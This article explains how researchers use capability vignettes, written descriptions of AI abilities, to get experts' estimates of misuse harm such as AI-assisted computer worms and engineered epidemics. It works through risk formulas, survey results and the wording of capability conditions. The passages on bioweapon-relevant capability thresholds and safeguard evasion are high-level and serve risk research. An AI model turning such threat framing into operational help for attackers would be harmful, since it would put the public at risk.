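# Capability vignettes: asking domain experts how much harm a described level of AI would cause

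## What a capability vignette is and how it feeds a risk estimate

A capability vignette is a short written description of what an AI system can do. A specialist assumes the description is true and estimates how much harm would follow. Researchers use vignettes to get estimates from people who understand epidemics or cyberattacks but have no special knowledge of AI. For example, a virologist reads that an AI model has reached a certain level and judges how dangerous that would be, leaving others to predict whether and when a model will reach that level.

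Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, put one such vignette to a small group of cybersecurity specialists and experienced forecasters. Worms are malicious programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. Respondents had to suppose that a study at the end of 2025 had found that a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, working alone with access to the leading AI models, could develop attack code of the most powerful class within three months of full-time effort. They then gave the probability that at least one worm attack would cause more than $10 billion of damage in 2026, both under the vignette and assuming that AI improved no further. The median probability was roughly three times higher under the vignette than with no further improvement.

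The statement about the quarter of hackers is the *capability condition*, the exact claim respondents are asked to assume. The harm is a worm attack costing more than $10 billion, and the period is the year 2026. The *baseline* is the estimate used for comparison, which assumes no further AI progress. Each of these affects what the answer means. An attack costing $1 billion is more likely than one costing $10 billion, and an attack is more likely over two years than over one. A probability of 6%, for example, could be alarming or ordinary, depending on the baseline.

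The answer to a vignette is called a *conditional estimate*. It usually comes from a *domain expert*, a specialist in the field where the harm would occur. Many studies also ask *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. *Uplift* is how much access to an AI system increases what people can achieve, or increases risk. The capability condition is often a score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test tasks for AI systems, or a result from an *uplift study*, an experiment that compares people who have an AI system with people who do not on the same task.

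### Elicitation and risk models

Risk analysts use *expert elicitation*, which means asking specialists for numerical estimates, when there is too little data for statistics. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the nuclear power industry has long used it, and that little data yet links realised harm to AI. Elicitation is more demanding than an opinion poll. The organisers fix the wording of the questions, supply background reading and usually ask for a range as well as a single figure. In the Delphi method, respondents answer in several rounds and revise their figures after seeing the others' anonymous estimates and reasons. Murray and colleagues use a modified version.

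The numbers can go into a *risk model*, which traces the steps from a capability to a harm and estimates the size or probability of the result. The worm model is a fairly simple one. Halstead and Righetti sort attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class *i* they multiply the probability that its members are able to launch a damaging worm by the probability that at least one of them would be willing. That gives p_i, the chance of an attack from that class within a year. The chance of an attack from anyone is then

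P(attack) = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_5),

and multiplying by the damage of an attack gives the expected loss.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were only two classes, with chances of 10% and 20%, and that an attack would cost $10 billion. P(attack) is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%, and the expected loss is $2.8 billion a year. Now let the experts assume a vignette under which the second class becomes far more able, so that its chance rises to 50%. P(attack) becomes 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%, the expected loss $5.5 billion, and the uplift $2.7 billion a year. The vignette has entered the model through a single term, the ability of one class of attacker. (The multiplication assumes that the classes act independently, which copycat attacks would upset.)

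The alternative is to ask for the overall probability directly. Respondents then don't have to accept the researchers' account of how attacks come about. But estimates of the separate terms show where respondents disagree, for instance over whether states would want to release a worm at all. Halstead and Righetti asked for both the separate terms and the overall probability. For the damage term, they used their own estimate instead of surveying respondents, since that term depends more on economics than on computer security.

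### Splitting the estimate

P(H|C) is the probability of the harm H given the capability condition C, meaning the share of futures with the capability in which the harm also happens. It does not necessarily measure how much harm the capability causes, because it also depends on what else tends to be true in those futures. In a future where hackers get a great deal of help from AI, defenders probably do too, and an expert estimating P(H|C) should account for that.

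Decision-makers often want to know P(H), the overall probability of the disaster. Estimating it requires both forecasting AI progress and understanding the disaster, and few people are good at both. Murray and colleagues found so few experts in both AI and the particular risk fields that they experimented with using language models as estimators instead.

Domain experts have forecast AI progress badly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Most participants thought that AI would match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting benchmark only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The cybersecurity specialists in the worm survey expected the capability in their vignette to arrive in 2031, a date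 that Halstead and Righetti now call conservative in view of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. Superforecasters did little better in either study. These results don't prove that AI specialists would have come closer, but they are a good reason not to let a virologist's estimate of epidemic risk depend on their guess about AI progress.

*Sequential conditioning* keeps the two judgements apart. AI specialists judge how likely the capability is, domain experts judge the harm with and without it, and a standard rule of probability puts the pieces together:

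P(H) = P(C) × P(H|C) + P(not C) × P(H|not C).

Take invented numbers again. AI specialists give the capability a probability of 0.4. Domain experts put the annual risk of an epidemic at 1.5% if the capability arrives and at 0.3% if it does not. Then

P(H) = 0.4 × 1.5% + 0.6 × 0.3% = 0.60% + 0.18% = 0.78%.

One part of the estimate can also go out of date without the others. If a test next month shows that the capability exists, P(C) becomes 1, the right-hand term drops out and the estimate moves to 1.5%, without anyone having to ask the epidemic experts again. Something close to this happened with the virology benchmark. The median expert had put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 1.5% if AI matched the virologists, and AI turned out to have matched them already. The 1.5% figure applies only roughly, because the experts had imagined the result arriving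 in early 2026 and were judging the risk for 2028.

The work does not always divide neatly. A condition about what novices achieve with AI in a laboratory is partly a claim about novices, and knowing virology does not seem to help people predict how beginners will perform. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of an uplift study in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without language models. The 17 virologists did worst. Their median prediction was that 30% of novices would complete the three core tasks with the internet alone and 40% with language models as well, but the true figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. The groups were small, and the differences between them could be due to chance.

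### The baseline is not always "not C"

Anyone who fills in the formula from a published study has to check what the study's baseline means. In the biorisk survey, the median expert estimate was 0.3% for the baseline risk and 1.5% for the risk under the virology condition. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the baseline estimate as the risk "unconditionally", so 0.3% is an estimate of P(H), not P(H|not C), and already includes each respondent's expectations about AI. The invented example above used the same two figures but treated 0.3% as P(H|not C).

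If 0.3% is the total risk, the probability of the capability, P(C), cannot be 0.4, because 0.4 × 1.5% is 0.6%, twice that total. The figures are consistent only if P(C) is 0.2 or less. If P(C) is 0.1, the risk without the capability is about 0.17%, so the capability multiplies the risk by nine, compared with five when the baseline is the unconditional risk. This is only a rough check, because group medians need not obey the formula exactly even when every respondent's answers do. For people who thought the capability was many years off, P(C) was close to zero and the two baselines were nearly equal. The baselines differ more as the capability becomes likely, which is when the estimate matters most.

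Other studies use different baselines. The worm survey's baseline, "no further improvements in AI", is narrower than "not C", since models could improve and still help only a tenth of hackers reach the required level. Murray and colleagues start from attackers who make little or no use of AI. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, asked respondents to compare a slow future, where AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, with a rapid one, where it matches or surpasses the best humans in mental and physical work. The median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% in the slow future and 10% in the rapid one. Calculating P(H) from such a pair of estimates requires a further term for the futures in between.

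With several conditions, the sum has one term for each, and the conditions must cover every possibility without overlapping. Parry and colleagues asked for the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 under different results of a repeated trial. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the novices with language models succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if 50% did. If these results stand for low, middle and high bands, with invented probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, then P(H) is 0.7 × 0.3% + 0.2 × 0.7% + 0.1 × 1.3% = 0.48%. The same respondents also forecast the trials themselves. Their median forecast for a repeat in 2030 was an 11% success rate, which implies that most of the probability belongs near the low end.

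### What the split demands of both groups

Both groups must mean the same thing by C in the formula. If the AI specialists have a test score in mind while the biologists imagine an AI that patiently tutors every amateur, the product of their answers isn't the probability of any particular event. This is a large part of why researchers like to state the condition as a test result or a trial outcome, which people from either field can read the same way.

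The domain expert also has to assume C while answering, which is hard for someone who finds the description far-fetched. Suppose an expert would estimate the risk at 1.5% with the capability and 0.3% without it, but she only half believes the vignette and answers 0.9%, midway between them. The AI specialists' 0.4 already accounts for the chance that the capability never arrives, so her answer counts that chance a second time and lowers the total from 0.78% to 0.54%. No one could tell from the 0.9% alone that she had done this.

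### Where the method comes from

Vignettes come from survey research. Alexander and Becker, in *The Use of Vignettes in Survey Research* (1978), recommended replacing abstract questions with short descriptions of a person or situation. Everyone then responds to the same concrete circumstances, and a researcher can vary the details systematically to see which ones change the answers. Finch, in *The Vignette Technique in Survey Research* (1987), used brief stories about invented characters to study beliefs about family obligations. Both papers were concerned with respondents' own attitudes, whereas experts responding to a capability vignette estimate something in the world, and their estimates can be wrong.

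Conditional questions come from engineering. An analyst drawing an *event tree* starts from a mishap, such as a failed component, and follows the branching consequences, assigning each branch a probability that takes everything before it as given. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), whose work Murray and colleagues review, apply this to AI by multiplying the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that harm occurs if someone does. Their chain covers only futures that contain the capability, while sequential conditioning also includes the harm that would occur without it.

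### Where the number goes

AI developers have adopted safety policies built on *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a company commits to extra safeguards. Murray and colleagues object that such thresholds measure the source of a risk but not the risk itself. A conditional estimate can connect the two by estimating how much harm a given capability would cause. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) assumed that AI caused a ten-percentage-point rise in the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that it also helped with planning an attack. He estimated that the annual probability of an epidemic started by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That is about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which he values at roughly $100 billion, the level of severe harm in OpenAI's framework.

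Eleven reviewers gave somewhat lower figures, with a median increase of 6,000 expected deaths. At the same value per death, that is about $50 billion, which would be below the threshold. Two sets of estimates can therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold even when they agree closely by the standards of this field.

Estimates of this kind are also used in *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), a hypothetical developer combines experts' survey judgements about the threat with capability test results. The developer estimates the risk if it never deploys its AI assistant and the risk if it deploys the assistant with safeguards, then takes the difference. If this difference exceeds a threshold set in advance, the developer does not deploy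 the assistant.

The experts' estimates cannot determine where that threshold should be. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI companies, uses $1 billion in economic harm, a hundredth of OpenAI's figure. Halstead and Righetti leave the choice of an acceptable level to others.

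## What the description of the capability must settle

A vignette can describe a capability as a benchmark score, the result of an uplift study, a list of tasks the system can do, or a narrative of a future world. The choice affects how much the expert has to fill in herself. It also affects who can understand the condition, because a test score familiar to AI specialists may mean little to a virologist.

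### Benchmark scores

A benchmark condition fixes the questions, the marking and the score, so AI specialists can forecast it and anyone can later check whether it has come true. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a widely used measure called the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in a human expert's working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 a model would reach an 80% success rate on software tasks of eight hours or more. The experts also expected the horizon at that success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. A vignette that describes a score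 as far off can therefore be out of date within months.

A security specialist who assumes the eight-hour result still does not know whether the software tasks resemble breaking into a network, or whether a failure rate of one in five matters to an attacker who can try again. Murray and colleagues add that one score may reflect several capabilities, and that a capability of little concern by itself can become dangerous when combined with another. If the vignette gives only a single score, the expert has to guess the model's other abilities.

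No single benchmark compares models faithfully. METR (2025) describes a way around this in a survey about AI speeding up AI research. The survey's condition relied on an imaginary panel of experts who would use benchmarks and other evidence to judge the relative economic value of different models. Such a condition covers more than any one test, but it is harder to check because two real panels might disagree.

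### What users achieve with the same models

A benchmark score usually describes a model working alone, but most misuse scenarios involve a person using one. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, measured the difference. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten came from mostly non-scientific backgrounds, such as film and English literature, and 47 had scientific or technical training and could program. They worked at a computer on tasks from eight benchmarks, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Some had only the internet, while others could also use leading models of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

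On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting, novices averaged 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with the models. Experts without AI averaged 22.2%. This comparison favors the novices, because they had up to 90 minutes for each task, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

The novices using AI often scored lower than the models did alone. On a test of molecular biology, the novices scored 25.3% and the models 49.2%. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, the novices scored 42.2% and the models 60.5%. Zhang and colleagues think the participants used the models poorly, and found that those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. About half of the participants with AI expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, novices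 with AI scored 27.8%, higher than the best model alone at 21.1%.

The author of a vignette could therefore describe AI models of this generation truthfully in at least three ways:

- A leading model outperforms 94% of expert virologists on the troubleshooting test, a result that Zhang and colleagues cite from earlier work.
- Novices with AI raise their average score on that test from 5% to 28%.
- Novices with AI complete core laboratory tasks no more often than novices without it, as happened in the trial that virologists predicted so badly.

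A biologist could reasonably estimate a different epidemic risk for each. Scale AI, a company that ran the novice study with the biosecurity group SecureBio, concludes that model capability alone does not determine risk.

An uplift result specifies who the users were, which tools they had, what they attempted and how well people did without AI. A biologist can usually understand it without knowing how language models work, but she still has to judge how a paid volunteer compares with a determined attacker, and how far success at tasks on a computer carries over to a laboratory.

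A vignette is also clearer if it gives the success rates both with and without AI, because a single ratio can mislead. Zhang and colleagues write that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is a ratio of odds, meaning right answers divided by wrong ones. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The two measures can differ much more at higher success rates. A rise from 50% to 80% also multiplies the odds by four, but it makes success only 1.6 times as common.

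### Lists of tasks

AI companies often describe dangerous capabilities as tasks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the cybersecurity thresholds of the AI developers that belong to the forum. Most are variations on two abilities: helping people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and carrying out a whole attack without human help.

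Security specialists can picture these tasks more easily than a benchmark score, because they know what the work involves. But a task list alone does not specify how often the system succeeds or what each attempt costs. Several companies refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and the forum notes that developers must judge for themselves what such words mean. Some thresholds concern targets that follow security "best practice", and there is also little agreement on what that is. Amazon defines the user more precisely, as someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations.

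Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of artificial general intelligence, an AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. This settles the required skill, breadth and cost, but nobody has a complete list of the tasks, so the institute asks when more than half of its panel will agree that such a system exists. A biosecurity specialist would learn little from this definition about how well the AI could do laboratory work, which is largely physical.

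A task list should also leave out the harm. Google DeepMind's first cyber threshold is uplift sufficient for "additional expected harm at severe scale". A company can use that as a policy, but an expert who assumes the threshold has been met is assuming part of what she is supposed to estimate.

### Narratives of a future world

The Forecasting Research Institute uses narratives in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, introduced. LEAP is a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, also asked economists and other groups about three scenarios for 2030, which they summarise roughly as follows:

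- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and handles half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. Robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI is an effective collaborator. Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can.
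- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people in most cognitive and physical tasks. It shortens years of research to months or days and outperforms all freelance software engineers. Robots can help in any home or factory.

Respondents also received instructions that narrow the meaning of these descriptions. The scenarios describe what AI can do, even if regulation or social norms delay its use. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people. If some abilities advance faster than others, respondents choose the scenario that fits best overall. "Slow" is therefore also the best match for a world in which AI falls well short of the slow description. An expert estimating harm under slow progress has to decide whether to imagine the scenario as written or everything below the moderate one.

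Almost anyone can understand a narrative, and it suits broad outcomes for which no single test is very relevant. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same study, reports that economists on average gave the moderate scenario a probability of 47% and the rapid one 14%. The median economist forecast annual US economic growth of 3.5% for 2050 under rapid progress, compared with 2.5% with no scenario assumed. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, a LEAP survey from June and July 2026, applied the same three levels of progress to health. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid.

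A broad narrative can leave out details that matter to experts' answers. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because they had different beliefs about the speed of progress. Some of that disagreement may arise because people picture different worlds when they read the same scenario. For example, the summary of the rapid scenario does not specify whether the public can use the AI or whether its safeguards work, both of which could affect a virologist's estimate of harm.

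Estimating the probability of a narrative also takes care. In an early LEAP survey, respondents estimated what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute's report first presented as a probability. After criticism in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute reworded it to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose that scenario. Someone could be certain that 23% will choose the rapid scenario and still think it very unlikely to happen, so the figure can't be used as P(C) in the formula for total risk. Karger and colleagues avoided this problem by asking directly for the probability of each scenario.

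Other narratives include consequences as well as capabilities. In the "Take-Off" scenario of the UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Many workers also lose their jobs, safety gets less attention, and AI systems whose goals differ from people's intentions pose severe risks. This helps officials plan for a complete future, but an expert who used the scenario as a capability condition could not say how much of her estimate came from the AI's abilities and how much from the neglect of safety.

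### Details that change the answer

A vignette should specify whether the public, paying customers or only selected organisations can use the model, because the same model can pose very different risks depending on who has access. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models in June 2026. The models were as capable as before, but fewer people could misuse them.

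A model's **weights** are the numbers it learned in training. If a company keeps them closed, users reach the model through the company's servers, where the company can monitor requests and close accounts. If the weights are open, anyone with suitable computers can run a private copy, which the company cannot take back.

The author should state whether the condition describes the model with or without its safeguards. In the novice study, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards, judging by the absence of complaints in their written comments. But when Zhang and colleagues tested four models alone on a long virology task, two refused most or all of the requests.

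The description must specify how skilled the attackers are and how many of them there are. Otherwise, one expert might imagine a single gifted graduate student while another imagines ten thousand amateurs, and they would be estimating different risks. Most company thresholds concern attackers with little skill. The Frontier Model Forum points out that highly skilled, well-resourced groups may gain less from AI at first but could do the greatest harm. It leaves open how to compare a large gain for one attacker with small gains for many.

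The description must say how much the capability costs to use, because one that costs $100,000 per attempt may be useful to a state but not to a lone amateur. Vignettes often leave cost out, although the LEAP scenarios and the institute's definition of general intelligence both set limits on it.

The vignette should say when the capability arrived and when the period for the harm begins and ends, because people need time to discover a new tool and learn to use it. One economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues noted that the median manufacturing company took 50 years to switch to electricity. Attackers may well move faster, but if a capability appears in December and the period for the harm ends the following December, they have only a year to use it.

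An AI that finds flaws in software can help attackers exploit them or defenders repair them. The result depends partly on who has it first and how quickly defenders can act on what they learn.

An author can knowingly leave some of these details open by telling the expert to use her own expectations. Suppose she puts the risk of an epidemic at 2% if the weights are open and 0.5% if they are closed, and thinks there is a 25% chance that they are open. Her answer should be

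0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 0.5% = 0.875%.

If the vignette doesn't specify whether the model's weights are open or closed, one expert may assume open weights and answer 2%, while another assumes closed weights and answers 0.5%. Their answers would differ fourfold even if they agreed completely about epidemics.

The description should leave open the questions that the domain expert is there to judge, such as how many people would want to start an epidemic. Extra detail can also distort the probabilities people give.

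### Rewriting a vague condition

The statement "AI can help novices build weapons" was arguably true of the first chatbot that could explain a chemistry textbook. An expert cannot estimate the resulting harm without deciding for herself what "help" means.

Comparing people with and without AI makes the statement measurable: "In a trial, more novices succeeded with AI than with the internet alone." But this would be true even if 6% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, so the next version adds figures: "In a trial, at least 20% of novices succeeded with AI, compared with 5% who had only the internet." It includes "at least" because AI specialists have to forecast the condition, and hardly any trial would produce a result of exactly 20%.

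The statement still does not say who the novices are or what they succeeded at. Nobody could ethically run a trial in which people build weapons, so the task has to be a harmless substitute. A better version would be: "In a trial, science graduates with no laboratory experience each worked alone for six months on a harmless project that independent virologists consider as difficult as making a dangerous virus. At least 20% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those with only the internet."

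Adding access, safeguards, cost, dates and defenders gives a condition that an expert can use:

> In a trial, science graduates with no laboratory experience each worked alone for six months on a harmless project that independent virologists consider as difficult as making a dangerous virus. At least 20% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those who had only the internet. The AI models had closed weights and their normal public safeguards. Anyone, including hospitals, vaccine makers and public health agencies, could use them for an ordinary monthly subscription. The models had been on sale for a year when the results appeared in December 2027.

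The expert then estimates the probability that a human-caused epidemic will kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. For comparison, she answers again assuming the trial found a 5% success rate in both groups. These numbers are invented, but a virologist and an AI specialist would now have much the same event in mind.

The condition still depends on someone running the trial, so it may be false even if the capability exists. AI specialists should therefore forecast what such a trial would find, whether or not anyone runs it.

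### Two readings of "assume C"

A virologist who fully accepts this condition can still interpret the instruction to assume it in two ways. She can take the trial result as evidence that AI in general has advanced quickly, for attackers and defenders alike. Or she can add only this capability and keep her present expectations about everything else.

Suppose the probability of fast AI progress is 30%. Capability C arrives with probability 80% if progress is fast and 10% if it is not. Given C, the risk of harm is 3% if progress is fast and 1% if it is not.

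If the expert treats C as news, she first revises her estimate of how fast AI has progressed:

P(C) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

P(fast|C) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 0.77

P(H|C) ≈ 0.77 × 3% + 0.23 × 1% ≈ 2.5%

If she treats C as a single change, the probability of fast progress stays at 0.3, and the risk is

0.3 × 3% + 0.7 × 1% = 1.6%.

Two experts who agree on every number in the example can therefore give answers of 2.5% and 1.6%.

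The choice matters even more for measuring uplift. Suppose that without C the risk would be 2% if progress is fast and 0.5% if it is not. Someone who learns that C has not arrived should lower the probability of fast progress to about 0.09, which makes the risk about 0.6%. The difference between futures with and without C is about 1.9 percentage points. If the probability of fast progress instead stays at 0.3, the risk without C is 0.95% and the difference is only 0.65 points. About two-thirds of the 1.9 points therefore comes from the general speed of AI progress, of which C is only a sign.

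Survey answers suggest that respondents treat a stated condition at least partly as evidence about what else is true. In the LEAP survey on major risks, the median expert expected Americans to report cybercrime losses of $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow through 2030, and $31 billion if it is rapid by 2030. Since an AI system built in 2030 cannot cause losses in 2026, the experts must have taken rapid progress by 2030 as a sign that faster progress, or something that goes with it, was already under way. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore claims only that its scenarios "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress.

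Written explanations don't always show which reading a person used. One superforecaster in the survey by Karger and colleagues lowered their growth forecast under slow progress, presuming that spending on data centres would fall. That fall belongs only in the news reading if it caused the slow progress, but in both readings if it happened because disappointing progress led investors to withdraw.

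Writers on causation have long made this distinction. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes P(H|C) for the probability of H when someone observes C, and P(H|do(C)) for its probability when someone brings C about. The two probabilities differ when a common cause, here fast AI progress, affects both C and H. The same problem appears in proposals to choose policies through prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen if a government adopts a policy. Critics object that the prices would reflect the circumstances in which governments tend to adopt the policy, as well as its effects. One suggested remedy is to make a small share of the decisions at random.

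An uplift study can randomly assign access to AI, which shows what AI does for the participants. It can't show what would happen once millions of people, including defenders, had the same access, because nobody can randomize the arrival of AI capabilities.

The news reading is right for estimating total risk, because the formula that combines the two groups' estimates requires it. In the example, the formula gives a total of 1.225% with the news figures and 1.15% with the single-change figures. The news reading also suits a government that has just seen a test result and wants to know how worried to be. The single-change reading suits decisions about one model, such as whether to release it or how much a safeguard is worth. A company that releases a model should not count the risk from all other AI progress as an effect of its decision, because the release does not speed up all that progress.

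Researchers can word the question to point experts towards one reading. They can write "Suppose you learn that the trial found this result" to encourage experts to treat the result as news. They can write "Suppose this capability existed and everything else were as you now expect" to have experts change only one thing, though this can be hard to imagine if the capability would hardly ever appear alone. Researchers can also ask separately for the risk given C under fast progress and under slower progress, which are the 3% and 1% in the example. They can then calculate either figure from those two answers and the AI specialists' forecasts. This takes more questions, and researchers must define "fast progress" as carefully as C.

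## Vignettes in biosecurity elicitations

The virology figures in the earlier examples come from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2025. Respondents estimated the baseline risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also estimated the risk under thirteen capability conditions, and under conditions that combined a capability with safeguards.

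In the main comparison, respondents had to imagine results arriving in the first quarter of 2026, which left attackers and defenders at least 21 months to prepare before 2028. They answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to a TIME article republished on the website Wish Pittsburgh, so the imagined results were about a year away.

Of the 46 specialists, 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity alone and 8 in laboratory biology alone. More than three-quarters had a doctorate. They included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, members of an engineering biology consortium, people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think-tank researchers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that a panel of this kind also needs specialists in biological weapons, who can judge whether a threat is realistic,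 and people who work in biological defence. A virologist who knows how hard a virus is to make may be no better than anyone else at estimating how many people would want to release one.

Respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute survey also estimated how long an attacker would keep trying, how often attackers would succeed in the laboratory, how many people would intend to attack, and how many might die. Righetti, who co-wrote the survey, used these answers in his own report on bioterrorism.

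### A test score and a trained novice

The Forecasting Research Institute notes that several other conditions also raised the median expert's estimate fivefold, as the virology test did. The superforecasters gave similar answers. The table compares some of the 2025 medians with those from the later survey by Parry and colleagues, whose respondents assumed different results from a repeated laboratory trial. The later survey's definition of harm was slightly broader, since an outbreak also counted if it caused $1 trillion in damage.

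| Survey | Assumed condition | Median risk in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, experts | None | 0.3% |
| 2025, experts | AI matches a top team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| 2025, experts | AI enables 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| 2025, experts | The same, with two safeguards | 0.4% |
| Laboratory trial, all respondents | 5% of novices with AI succeed | 0.3% |
| Laboratory trial, all respondents | 25% of novices with AI succeed | 0.7% |
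| Laboratory trial, all respondents | 50% of novices with AI succeed | 1.3% |

Taken literally, the two capability conditions in the 2025 survey describe very different situations. An AI model can match virologists on a troubleshooting test before any beginner has made anything with its help, whereas if half of non-experts can make a living influenza virus, that help has already worked. Yet experts gave an estimate about a quarter of a percentage point higher for the test score. That gap is too small to show that they feared the score more, but they plainly did not treat non-experts being able to make the virus as several times worse.

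The experts may have treated the score as evidence that AI was progressing much faster than they had thought. Most expected it only after 2030, so a score in early 2026 would imply faster progress, with nearly two more years of it before 2028. A high score also doesn't specify the model's other abilities, including how much it could help trained scientists, whereas the influenza condition directs attention to beginners. But the medians would look the same if many experts gave a rough figure for "dangerous AI", about five times the baseline, whenever a condition sounded serious.

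Respondents do seem to react to the size of the described capability when nothing else changes. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, each extra ten percentage points of novice success added a little over 0.2 points to the median risk. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because respondents saw 5%, 25% and 50% in the same question and could guess that the number should matter. An expert who saw only the 25% version might have answered differently.

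### Adding safeguards to the vignette

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts to assume that AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus, and then to suppose that two safeguards were also in place. One required companies to keep the weights of leading models closed and to protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. The other required companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers and orders. With both safeguards, the experts' median forecast fell close to the baseline in either scenario.

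The institute concludes that the safeguards nearly cancel the increase in risk from AI. In the 50% case, they removed 0.85 of the 0.95 points that the capability had added. However, this compares a world with new screening laws to a baseline that reflects whatever laws the experts expected. Screening would also hinder attackers who never use AI.

Suppose the two safeguards would lower the risk without the capability from 0.3% to 0.1% (the 0.1% is invented). With the safeguards, the capability would then still raise the risk from 0.1% to 0.4%, even though 0.4% is close to the original baseline. To find out how much of AI's effect remains, researchers would also have to ask experts for the baseline with the same safeguards. The 0.4% is still useful to a government that wants to know the total risk that would remain if it passed the law.

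### Righetti's thresholds

Righetti considered a narrower harm, an epidemic started on purpose by one person or a group of up to five, without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. The epidemic must cause more than 10,000 deaths, a tenth of the figure in the survey. His estimate excludes accidents and state weapons programmes, so he suggests treating it as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI.

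Many of the specialists Righetti interviewed thought that several imperfect barriers, rather than a single obstacle, prevent such attacks today, and that any of them might stop a given attacker. He therefore defined three capability thresholds that could weaken different barriers, and combined the thresholds into scenarios.

The threshold he calls "AI Lab Coach" is met if a randomised trial finds that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. "AI Ops Coach" is met if graduates who spend two weeks on an attack plan with AI receive an average score of 7 out of 9 from judges appointed by the US national security community. "Virus Discovery" is met if AI helps a team of experts, working in a secure setting, design a virus that most such judges consider likely to be comparable to COVID-19.

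The time limit in the laboratory condition greatly affects the harm. Righetti assumes that of the attackers willing to spend a month on the attempt, 32% would continue for three months and only 8% for a year. An AI model that lets people succeed within three months would therefore help four times as many of them as one that requires a year of effort. If a vignette specified only that AI "enables" graduates to make a virus, each expert would have to choose a time limit.

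### From the trial result to the annual risk

Righetti's model multiplies six terms:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D.

A is the number of people with a given education and enough money to try. L is the share who could make the virus in a laboratory, and O is the share of those who could also overcome the practical obstacles outside it. R is the share who would attempt an attack in a given year. E is the probability that an attack becomes an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does. The first four terms differ between three groups of people. Arrows in the table mark values that Righetti changed for the scenario in which AI crosses both the Lab Coach and Ops Coach thresholds.

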